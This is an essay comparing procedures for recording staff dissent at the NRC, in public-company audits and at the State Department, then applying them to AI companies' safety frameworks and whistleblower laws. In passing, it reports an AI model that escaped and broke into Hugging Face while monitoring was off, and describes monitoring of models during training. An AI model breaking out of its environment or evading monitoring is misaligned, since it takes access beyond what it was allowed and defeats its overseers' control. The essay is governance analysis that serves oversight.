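An NRC inspection report or proposed rule goes through "concurrence", in which the people who wrote and reviewed it sign off before a manager issues it. Ten inspectors and supervisors signed one 2014 report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Anyone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft can refuse to sign and file a non-concurrence instead. Contractors can't. Under the directive issued by the NRC (2020), the procedure runs as follows:

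1. The employee first tries to settle the matter by talking to a supervisor. If that fails, the employee normally has five business days to fill in a form giving the reasons, the possible effect on the agency's work and an alternative.
2. A programme manager in the enforcement office checks that the employee is eligible, and may bring the two sides together for another attempt at agreement.
3. The supervisor reads the form and signs it. If the employee has asked for a written evaluation, the supervisor must also add comments.
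4. A senior executive, normally the one above the manager who will sign the document, takes charge and names a coordinator. The coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, then writes an evaluation and the reasons for the agency's decision.
5. The draft goes back to everyone in the chain with the form attached, and people who have already signed can withdraw their agreement.
6. The manager issues the document after the senior executive has signed the evaluation. In rare cases the manager can issue it sooner, after coordinating with the director of enforcement.

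The procedure has no deadline of its own and follows the document's schedule. Managers are supposed to extend that schedule if they need more time, and they must not hold the employee responsible for the delay. This gives an ordinary reviewer leverage, because the document normally has to wait for an answer.

An employee can also object more quietly by asking to come off the list of people who must agree to a document. The NRC then deletes that person's signature block from the official copy, although the supervisor has to tell the others about the disagreement. If an employee files a non-concurrence and later agrees to the document, perhaps because somebody fixed the problem, the final version doesn't show the objection, and the NRC keeps the form separately. Somebody who reads only the final documents will therefore see only the objections that failed, whereas jurors in a product case mostly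 see the warnings that came true.

### Objecting to a settled position

A DPO can challenge almost any established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission. Employees and contractors can file one, although only employees can appeal. The filer has to explain what is wrong with the position, what will happen if the agency keeps it and what the agency should do instead, and rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. The NRC (2023) set these goals for each stage:

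| Stage | Who acts | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Programme manager and director of enforcement | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal settlement | Programme manager, filer and decision-maker | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | The same people | 10 |
| Panel's report | Normally three experts | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the office or region that took the position | 30 |
| Appeal, if the filer makes one | Executive director for operations, or the commissioners | 77 |

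The first five stages add up to 135 business days, or about six months. With an appeal, a case should take around ten months.

The filer can suggest panel members, and the panel normally includes one of them. Its chair usually comes from a different office and can't be the filer's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the agency keeps out anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel and the filer agree on a written summary of the issues, which sets the scope of the review. The panel is not supposed to weigh the filer's qualifications or motives.

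The panel only advises, however. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and can reject the panel's conclusions as long as the written decision gives reasons. This seems the weakest part of the design, since that person may be defending the office's own work. An appeal goes to someone more senior, but it doesn't require a new panel, and there is no further appeal inside the agency.

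An employee who wants to stay unnamed can ask a manager or the programme manager to file on their behalf. This protection is limited because the Freedom of Information Act covers DPO records. The NRC does not accept a wholly anonymous DPO and may refer the matter to its investigators instead.

When a case closes, the NRC keeps the submission, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal in one file for 30 years. It posts closed cases on an internal website. Filers can ask for publication, with their names removed if they like, but managers decide. If a public DPO bears on a rule that the agency has put out for comment, it must mention the DPO in the official notice. If a filer withdraws, the agency keeps the file but doesn't post it, so staff may never learn of a case that ended in an informal deal.

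Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures after the plant's owner identified a new earthquake fault nearby in 2008. He first filed a non-concurrence, then in 2013 a DPO arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it met the earthquake requirements in its licence. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, about 14 months after he filed the DPO. The Associated Press had already published the story by then.

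### How often staff use them, and what changes

An NRC poster charts non-concurrences filed each year from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that the agency receives fewer than a dozen differing professional opinions (DPOs) a year. The agency makes "hundreds if not thousands" of decisions a year (NRC (2014)). Nearly 3,000 of its employees answered a survey in 2012, so even a busy year would bring only about one filing for every hundred employees.

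Few filings could mean that staff settle most disagreements by talking, as the directives intend, or that they are afraid to file. John Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed both procedures for the NRC's enforcement office and warned against drawing conclusions from a rise or fall in filings, since either can happen for good or bad reasons.

It is even harder to say how often an objection changes a decision. Harrison recommended that the NRC start tracking which cases "made a positive difference", which implies that it wasn't doing so. The agency's tracking systems could confirm only the complaint that cases took too long. Senior managers and staff largely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. That position is reasonable, but it removes much of the pressure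 to track outcomes.

Some objections have had an effect. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, argued during the 1990s that the agency was underestimating the danger of cracked tubes in reactors' steam generators. In 2001, about a decade after he first raised his concerns, the agency's outside advisers on reactor safety found that some of them had merit, and the NRC did further work on them.

### Fear of reprisal

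The NRC's inspector general regularly surveys the whole staff. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin' at the NRC*, compared the 2005, 2009 and 2012 surveys, each answered by between 2,269 and 3,404 people. By 2012, 91% had heard of the two procedures and 69% were willing to use them, but 18% thought that doing so would harm their careers. Only 61% thought employees could report the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

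Lochbaum compared these figures with a survey at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where workers found serious corrosion in the reactor vessel head in 2002. There, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, and the NRC kept the reactor shut until the owner improved its safety culture. The comparison embarrasses the NRC but is not quite fair. Willingness to file a formal case is a tougher test than feeling free to raise a concern, and the 39% who did not agree with the statement about truth probably include people who were unsure.

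By 2015 the figure for taking truth up the chain had risen slightly to 64%. That year, 20% of staff said they had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view, though several of them may have been thinking of the same case.

The most alarming figures come from surveys of people who had filed DPOs. In 2016, every respondent said that filing had brought them negative consequences. But Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, noted that every percentage that year was 0 or 100, so only one person may have answered. However, more than one filer told him privately that they had reported such consequences. From the 2013 percentages, he calculated that only about nine people had answered that year. The surveys were also voluntary, and filers who felt badly treated had more reason to reply. The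 results show that some filers believed the agency had punished them, but not what proportion did.

These figures come from a study of reprisal by Renee Pedersen, who had run both procedures for years. She circulated it inside the agency in January 2018, just before she retired. When Lochbaum requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, the NRC blacked out the survey percentages, saying it was protecting respondents' anonymity, but somebody sent him the full page. Pedersen had also asked the inspector general, the personnel and legal offices and the staff union about complaints, and concluded there might have been five reports of reprisal in three years. That could be a high rate, since staff probably filed no more than about 100 non-concurrences and DPOs in that time. But some of the five reports may have come from people who had raised concerns in other ways, and a report does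 not establish that reprisal occurred.

### Filers and deciders want different things

Harrison's review, finished in November 2018, gathered more than 400 concerns from earlier assessments, written comments and interviews with managers, filers and outsiders, including two power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists. He labelled each concern as being about effectiveness or efficiency, then compared the results by role. Filers worried mainly about whether the procedures worked, for instance whether reviewers were independent and would reach a sound conclusion. The managers who decided cases worried mainly about the time and staff required. Harrison said the project's biggest challenge was to make the procedures more effective while using fewer staff hours.

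Neither side had much data. The tracking systems had no information on the quality of reviews, and Harrison recommended that the agency start recording how many hours each case took.

He also thought that one person's bad experience could do lasting damage, because colleagues who saw it might keep their own objections to themselves. His main remedy was to bring in someone skilled at resolving conflict, such as an ombudsman (a neutral official who helps to settle disputes). He noted that NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer each had one. The 2023 DPO directive instead gives much of the mediating work to the programme manager, but it adopts many of his time-saving ideas, such as smaller panels, attempts at informal settlement and letting office heads hand cases to their deputies.

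### Changes at the NRC in 2025 and 2026

The balance has since moved further towards the decision-makers' concerns. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. A DPO with an appeal could take more than half that time, and a non-concurrence can delay the document itself. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a private meeting in June where former commissioners, managers and staff discussed the agency's culture. The agenda included improving DPOs and concurrence.

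Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that on 6 March 2026 the NRC introduced a revised programme intended to reduce the time spent on each differing view without weakening its commitment to safety. Some of the steps and deadlines in the older directives may have changed. Faster reviews could help filers, who also complained of delay, but unless the NRC measures the quality of its reviews, it can't know whether shortening them makes them worse.

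The revision also came as critics questioned whether the NRC could still act independently. In E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the wider changes "an experiment to test the tech bros' theory" that overregulation had held back nuclear power. Staff who object to one of these changes are now objecting to the president's policy as well as their manager's.

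On 18 September 2026 Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, wrote to its chairman, Ho Nieh, about the rewriting of 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. In the letter, posted on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked him to provide within 15 days every non-concurrence and DPO about these changes, along with management's responses. As members of the minority party, they could not compel the agency to hand over the files.

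Their request shows why a formal procedure is useful to outsiders. The NRC has already numbered the cases and filed the answers, so nobody needs to search email or guess who objected. The request also shows the risk to filers, some of whom may have asked the agency not to publish their cases.

### Disagreements inside an audit

Carl Bass was a technical expert at Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron. He objected to some of Enron's accounting, but the audit team overrode him, and memos in its files wrongly suggested that his group had agreed. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its Enron work in 2001, before Enron collapsed that December.

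Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies. The board's standard AS 1215 requires an audit file to show any disagreement over the final conclusions on a significant matter, and the basis on which the team resolved it. This covers disagreements among team members and with people they consulted, such as Bass. A team member who still disagrees with the final conclusions should record that too.

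The rule comes with strict record-keeping. The firm must finish assembling its file within 14 days of releasing the audit report (until recently it had 45) and keep it for seven years. After the deadline, auditors can add documents if they record the date, a name and the reason, but they can't remove any. If the file doesn't show that they did a piece of work, they need other persuasive evidence, and their word alone isn't enough. Auditors therefore have a strong reason to write things down, unlike the GM engineers who thought the company's lawyers didn't want notes.

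That incentive is much weaker for disagreements. Inspectors who find no record of a test will ask whether anyone did it, but they will probably take a missing record of disagreement to mean that everyone agreed.

PCAOB inspectors visit firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. They pick a sample of audits, often the riskier ones, read the files and question the teams. Each file must include a document identifying the significant issues, which lets an inspector go straight to the hard judgements. A recorded disagreement is a particularly good lead, because somebody who knew the client thought the conclusion was wrong. The partner in charge may therefore prefer to keep talking until nobody disagrees, which sometimes produces a better answer but sometimes only gets the junior person to give in.

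There is little evidence on how well auditors comply with the rules on recording disagreements. The PCAOB reports how often its inspectors find that a firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but not how many files contain a disagreement. Inspectors found this problem in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, though these figures overstate the rate across all audits because of how inspectors choose their sample. In many of these cases, someone on the team may have had doubts that were never recorded. Strict rules also don't stop determined cheating. In 2016 the board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, partly because its partners had altered audit papers before an inspection.

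### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created the Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, under Secretary of State William Rogers. The year before, about 250 of its employees had signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon had wanted to fire them.

Under the US State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's US citizen employees can use its Dissent Channel to object to substantive foreign policy, but not to personnel or management decisions. They don't need their superiors' approval. The Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary, should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Only a few senior officials receive the message. Anyone who punishes a dissenter, or reveals the dissenter's identity or message to unauthorised people,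 faces discipline.

Early practice was much worse than the rules. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, sent Washington a message in which 20 American officials condemned their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had him removed from the post, and his career never fully recovered.

The department usually receives only a handful of these messages a year, and most stay secret. The public mainly knows about those that leaked:

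- **Syria, 2016.** Fifty-one officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government. John Kerry, the secretary of state, met some of them, but the policy did not change.
- **Travel ban, 2017.** About 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's restrictions on visitors from several mostly Muslim countries. Drafts leaked before they had sent it, and the White House press secretary said that they should "get with the program" or go.
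- **Child soldiers, 2017.** About a dozen officials objected that Rex Tillerson, then secretary, had left Iraq, Myanmar and Afghanistan off a list of countries that use child soldiers. The head of policy planning replied in about five weeks, defending the decision because he thought those governments were making sincere efforts to stop. Iraq and Myanmar were on the list the following year.

The child soldiers case is the best of the three for judging the channel, because the reply leaked along with the objection. The reply met the deadline and engaged with the argument. Even so, nobody outside the department can tell whether the dissent influenced the later change.

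On 13 July 2021, 23 officials at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August. In March 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed the message. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, at first refused to hand it over, arguing that staff would stop using the channel if they expected politicians to read what they wrote. After McCaul threatened to hold Blinken in contempt, the department let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat read the message with the signatories' names removed, and later let the other members read it.

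This was probably about the best compromise they could have reached, since the committee needed to know what the embassy had warned of and when, but not who had signed. Blinken's argument also had some basis, since members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee asked fewer questions once they expected outsiders to read their words.

The channel has been under more strain since 2025. Early that year hundreds of diplomats protested against the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, but it went ahead. The department also began to judge diplomats for promotion partly on their "fidelity", including to their chain of command. The rules intend employees to be able to support the government's policy in public and dissent in private, but employees may reasonably wonder whether a promotion board will consider that fidelity. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much staff used the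 channel in 2026, because the messages are confidential.

### How the procedures compare

| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC DPO | Audit disagreement | Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Authors, contributors and reviewers of the draft | Employees and contractors | Members of the audit team | US citizen employees |
| Who must answer | Senior executive above the signer | Head of the office that took the position | The audit team, under its lead partner | Policy Planning Staff |
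| By when | Normally before the document goes out | 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal | Before the firm closes the file | Normally 30 to 60 working days |
| Who can read the file | Most NRC staff, and the public if managers agree | Most NRC staff, and the public if managers agree | The firm, inspectors and often courts | A few senior officials |
| What protects the filer | Ban on reprisal, no blame for delay | Ban on reprisal, filing through a manager | Nothing in the rule itself | Ban on reprisal, secrecy |

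The time limits matter most when a decision is hard to undo. Only a non-concurrence must normally be answered before the agency acts. Staff in Kabul dissented about a month before the city fell, so even a reply within the Dissent Channel's ordinary timetable could have come too late. The NRC lets managers act at once on a DPO that raises an immediate danger, but only if a manager accepts that the danger is immediate.

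The bans on reprisal are all hard to enforce, because a manager who wants to punish an objector will rarely say so and can nearly always find another reason for a poor review. The NRC's DPO directive directs managers to make sure that appraisals don't count participation against anyone, but it also allows unrelated personnel action against a filer. This is reasonable, since filing an objection shouldn't make someone immune from discipline. The filer therefore has to show that the stated reason is false, and would need dated evidence of how managers rated the filer's work before and after the objection.

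## What AI companies and the law now require

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks a new model needs another month of testing, and the head of the project disagrees. If the company's rules call for that month, the researcher can report a breach, and most large AI companies have a channel for doing so. If the danger is serious enough, the law may protect the researcher for telling a regulator. But if the rules leave the length of testing to the project head, nobody has broken a rule. In that case, a record of the disagreement and each side's reasons would help.

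Although a single whistleblowing policy can seem to cover reporting channels, the right to speak outside the company, and the record of dissent, companies and legislators have worked on the first two and done very little about the record.

### What OpenAI does with a safety concern

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns, in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* It did so after a public row over its non-disclosure agreements, which appeared to require staff to ask permission before reporting concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports.

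In the January 2026 version of its policy, OpenAI (2026) treats misconduct and "AI safety concerns" differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, gives it to an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally updates the employee within 30 days.

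At OpenAI, an AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers or anyone else. Examples include gaps in the launch process and weak monitoring. Staff should usually raise concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can also take them to the Compliance team, by name or anonymously. Compliance consults experts and checks "whether the right decision makers are making or have made" the decision, and whether they had enough information. It can then pass the concern to senior leaders or a committee of the board, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI writes that this process is "not considered a formal investigation", and sets no deadline for it.

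Compliance reviews how the company reached a decision, not whether the decision was right. That is defensible, since a compliance officer can't redo a technical assessment. At the NRC, though, a panel of experts examines the substance of a differing professional opinion, and the manager who decides must give written reasons. OpenAI promises to track each concern, but it doesn't promise to give the employee written reasons or to keep the file for any set period.

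Tracking also begins only when a concern reaches Compliance. The two employees who emailed executives about unmonitored models used the normal channels OpenAI recommends, so their warnings may never have been tracked.

The policy also contains a reminder that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is true, and it probably reduces complaints to Compliance from people whose objections were overruled. It also confirms that the policy isn't meant for recording such disagreements.

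The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a campaign group, called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). The group had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the earlier version, so it had some stake in the result. Its founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how often staff use internal reporting channels and what happens to their reports. OpenAI does not commit to this in the revised policy.

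### Who decides on a release

Each leading AI company has a safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework also specifies who decides whether to release a model.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and the chair makes any decision required of the group. Leaders can also act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI promises to document the group's "decision and reasoning", and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. No clause covers members who disagree, so the record could be the same whether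 the group was narrowly split or unanimous.

OpenAI is replacing this framework. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face and the company found that another, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The old framework still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold.

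Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a full argument about the risk, supported by evidence. Safety cases would help objectors, because a specific step in a written argument is easier to dispute than a general assurance that a model is safe.

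Anthropic goes further in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 8 July 2026. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models. Its experts draft the report, and the company asks staff to identify "potential methodological weaknesses, analytical gaps, or areas requiring additional evidence or clarification". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, receive the draft and the feedback and make the decision. They send the decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

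This is the closest any of the frameworks comes to bringing internal dissent to directors. But the feedback normally arrives after the two executives have decided. The policy doesn't require the executives to respond, and it leaves unclear whether directors receive the original comments or a summary. Because the policy covers comments on a periodic report, someone who objects to a training run in March may have nothing to comment on until May.

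Anthropic has a stricter rule for handling disagreement from outsiders. If a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and the company has blacked out information that matters to judging the risk, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller version. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish a written review that says whether it disagrees with any of the main claims and why. An outside reviewer's disagreement would therefore become public, while the same point from an employee might be recorded only as feedback.

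Anthropic staff can report breaches of the policy itself through a separate channel, anonymously if they wish. The company investigates each report, documents its findings and updates the board every quarter. When Anthropic first published the rules for this channel, AIWI pointed out that they were explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other policies, not yet public, dealt with other misconduct. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also mentions a general forum where employees can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. Disagreements over judgement would fit best there, but the company hasn't said whether anybody must reply.

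The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 offer less help to an employee who objects. Google DeepMind leaves decisions to internal councils, Meta leaves them to senior leaders it doesn't identify, and xAI mainly promises to assign "risk owners". The three companies may have changed their internal practices since then.

| Framework | Who advises | Who decides | What happens to disagreement |
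|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse | No clause; OpenAI documents the group's reasoning |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Staff experts, internal feedback, sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Feedback goes to the board; outside reviewers publish theirs |
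| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Teams that prepare the safety case | Internal councils | No clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Reviewers from several disciplines | Senior leaders | No clause |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not specified | No clause |

The companies' reporting channels also vary. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*). Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent, answered Transformer's questions about publishing one.

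### Speaking outside the company

OpenAI's policy lets staff report concerns at any time, without telling the company first, to an outside authority such as Congress, the securities regulator or the California attorney general's hotline. Journalists don't count as outside authorities, and the policy lists media leaks as misconduct. According to the policy's appendix, European Union law protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

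Independent safety researchers fall somewhere in between. They have no legal power to receive reports, but OpenAI's staff work with them, and the three researchers the company dismissed in October 2026 asked for clear rules on this.

Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. The promise doesn't permit anyone to publish confidential documents, so an employee could criticise a release without being free to show the evidence.

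Transformer's article is by one of the Guardian journalists who reported on the documents Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency. It describes sources who nearly always raised a concern informally, then through an official channel, and went to the press only when both had failed. That suggests a good internal procedure would prevent some leaks, although reporters are unlikely to hear from people whose employers answered them properly.

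### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first US state law with whistleblower protection specifically for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The act protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

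Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties:

- They must give covered employees a way to report these matters anonymously inside the company.
- They must update the person who reported every month on the investigation and on any action taken.
- They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

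An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. The NRC's filers, by contrast, must disprove the manager's stated reason for the punishment.

OpenAI's policy doesn't mention monthly updates. Its 30-day update applies to reports of misconduct, but an employee might reasonably file a report of catastrophic risk as an AI safety concern instead. The company may send monthly updates anyway, and it must follow the act whatever its policy contains.

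SB 53's protection is narrow. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year earlier, defined employees more broadly, and Transformer reports that SB 53 also set a higher threshold for what they can disclose. Even if SB 53 had been in force, the reviewers who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user would probably have had no claim under it, because they feared violence by one person. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but it wouldn't have helped them much either, unless OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police.

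SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This requirement may matter more, because an employee can report the company for breaking a promise in the framework.

OpenAI's framework for this purpose is its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. It commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. An objector could help identify those conditions. But the clause covers the company's reasons, and a company can describe conditions for failure without recording that one of its staff thinks they already exist.

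### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law already protects employees, including those outside risk roles, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

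Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. Under the directive, employers with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. They must keep a record of every report, but for no longer than necessary. In late 2025 the EU launched a tool for reporting AI concerns securely to its officials.

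The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering disagreement. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment of serious risks, so that they can show them to regulators on request. It also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as letting staff challenge decisions and anonymously surveying them on whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. An official could use these provisions to ask whether anybody had opposed a release. Still, a company could record a key decision and its reasons in full without mentioning any opposition, and the points about culture are only examples of what a company might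 do.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, which helps explain why these laws resemble each other. The frameworks contain little about internal disagreement, and legislators who started from them mostly added whistleblower protections instead.

### The federal bill

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law involving AI. Late that year, the publication Transformer judged that new federal protections were unlikely in the short term, partly because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and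 have to be reintroduced.

Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that ordinary whistleblower law may not fit the less familiar risks from AI. A worker can easily report a broken law, but a concern about, say, an AI system's growing power to persuade people is harder to fit into a category like public health.

### What Anthropic's listing adds

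Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. That brought it under rules that Alphabet and Meta have followed for years. Most of these rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

A listed company's audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee its accounts, must have procedures to receive, keep and deal with complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit these complaints confidentially and anonymously. Unlike most rules for AI companies, this one explicitly requires the company to keep complaints. It covers a complaint about a model's safety only if the complaint also concerns the accounts.

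Sarbanes-Oxley also forbids listed companies from punishing employees for reporting suspected shareholder fraud, certain other kinds of fraud or breaches of securities rules. It protects reports to a supervisor as well as to the government. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the employer's action against them.

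A safety objection could now qualify for protection if it contradicts what Anthropic tells investors. Suppose the company states that it monitors every powerful model during training, and an engineer emails a manager that it doesn't. The engineer may reasonably believe the statement misleads shareholders, so the email may be protected. An engineer who writes that the monitoring exists but isn't good enough has a much weaker claim, unless the company has told investors that it is.

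In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges, including one that it had no adequate system for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct. The SEC said that the people who wrote the company's disclosures therefore couldn't judge whether investors should know about the complaints. Activision Blizzard neither admitted nor denied the findings. Anthropic's lawyers might reasonably want a similar system for safety complaints, though the case doesn't establish that the company needs one.

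The listing has less effect on the rules about destroying documents. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun. The law applies to everyone, so it covered Anthropic before the listing and covers OpenAI now. Like the rules on lost evidence in lawsuits, it does not require anyone to create records.

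### The disagreements nobody has to record

The dispute over monitoring at OpenAI shows how much these rules leave out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% more computing. Before the escape, monitoring was a matter of judgement, and the two employees who disagreed left evidence of their disagreement only because they chose to write to executives.

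SB 53 would have required OpenAI to pass their warnings to its directors if they had used the anonymous channel and believed that the danger was catastrophic or that OpenAI was breaking its published framework. If they thought only that the company was taking an unwise risk, the act would not have required OpenAI to keep their objection or reply to it.

The same gap covers much of the argument that goes into a release. No current rule clearly requires a company to record that:

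- a member of its safety group voted against the recommendation
- the staff who ran a test thought the model had crossed a danger threshold and their manager thought it hadn't
- somebody asked for more time or an extra test and didn't get it
- a reviewer wanted to report a user to the police and lost the argument

The PCAOB's standard requires public company auditors to document internal disagreements. The nearest equivalent in AI is Anthropic's policy on internal feedback, which the company set itself and its board can change. Even a director's objection can go unrecorded, although a listed company must disclose the disagreement if the director resigns over it.

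Companies could close much of this gap without a new law. If the framework a large developer publishes under SB 53 included a commitment to record and answer objections, California's attorney general could penalise the developer for breaking it. That may also explain why companies have been slow to add one, since they would be legally bound to keep uncomfortable records.

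## How a dissent log for an AI company would work

A dissent log is an ongoing record in which staff enter objections to a decision, the decision-maker replies, and someone later adds what happened. No AI company seems to have published rules for one, but three proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe many of the parts it would need.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing a dissent log for AI companies. Under its proposal, companies would record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would cover the evidence, any challenge, who made the decision, whether the company could still undo it, and the outcome. An independent supervisor working inside the company would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The supervisor would keep challengers' names secret, but the record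 would include the name of anyone who overrode a warning. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in the idea.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how companies should report tests of whether a new model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It includes something like a minority report. Under one of its 28 criteria, a company has to state whether staff disagreed notably about the results, and how it dealt with any disagreement. If nobody disagreed, it has to say so. In the sample text, three of eight people on a safety team dissent. A panel of outside experts backs the majority by two to one but finds the minority's concerns technically sound, and the chief executive keeps the risk rating but orders an earlier retest. The standard covers only one kind of risk,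 and the company writes the summary itself.

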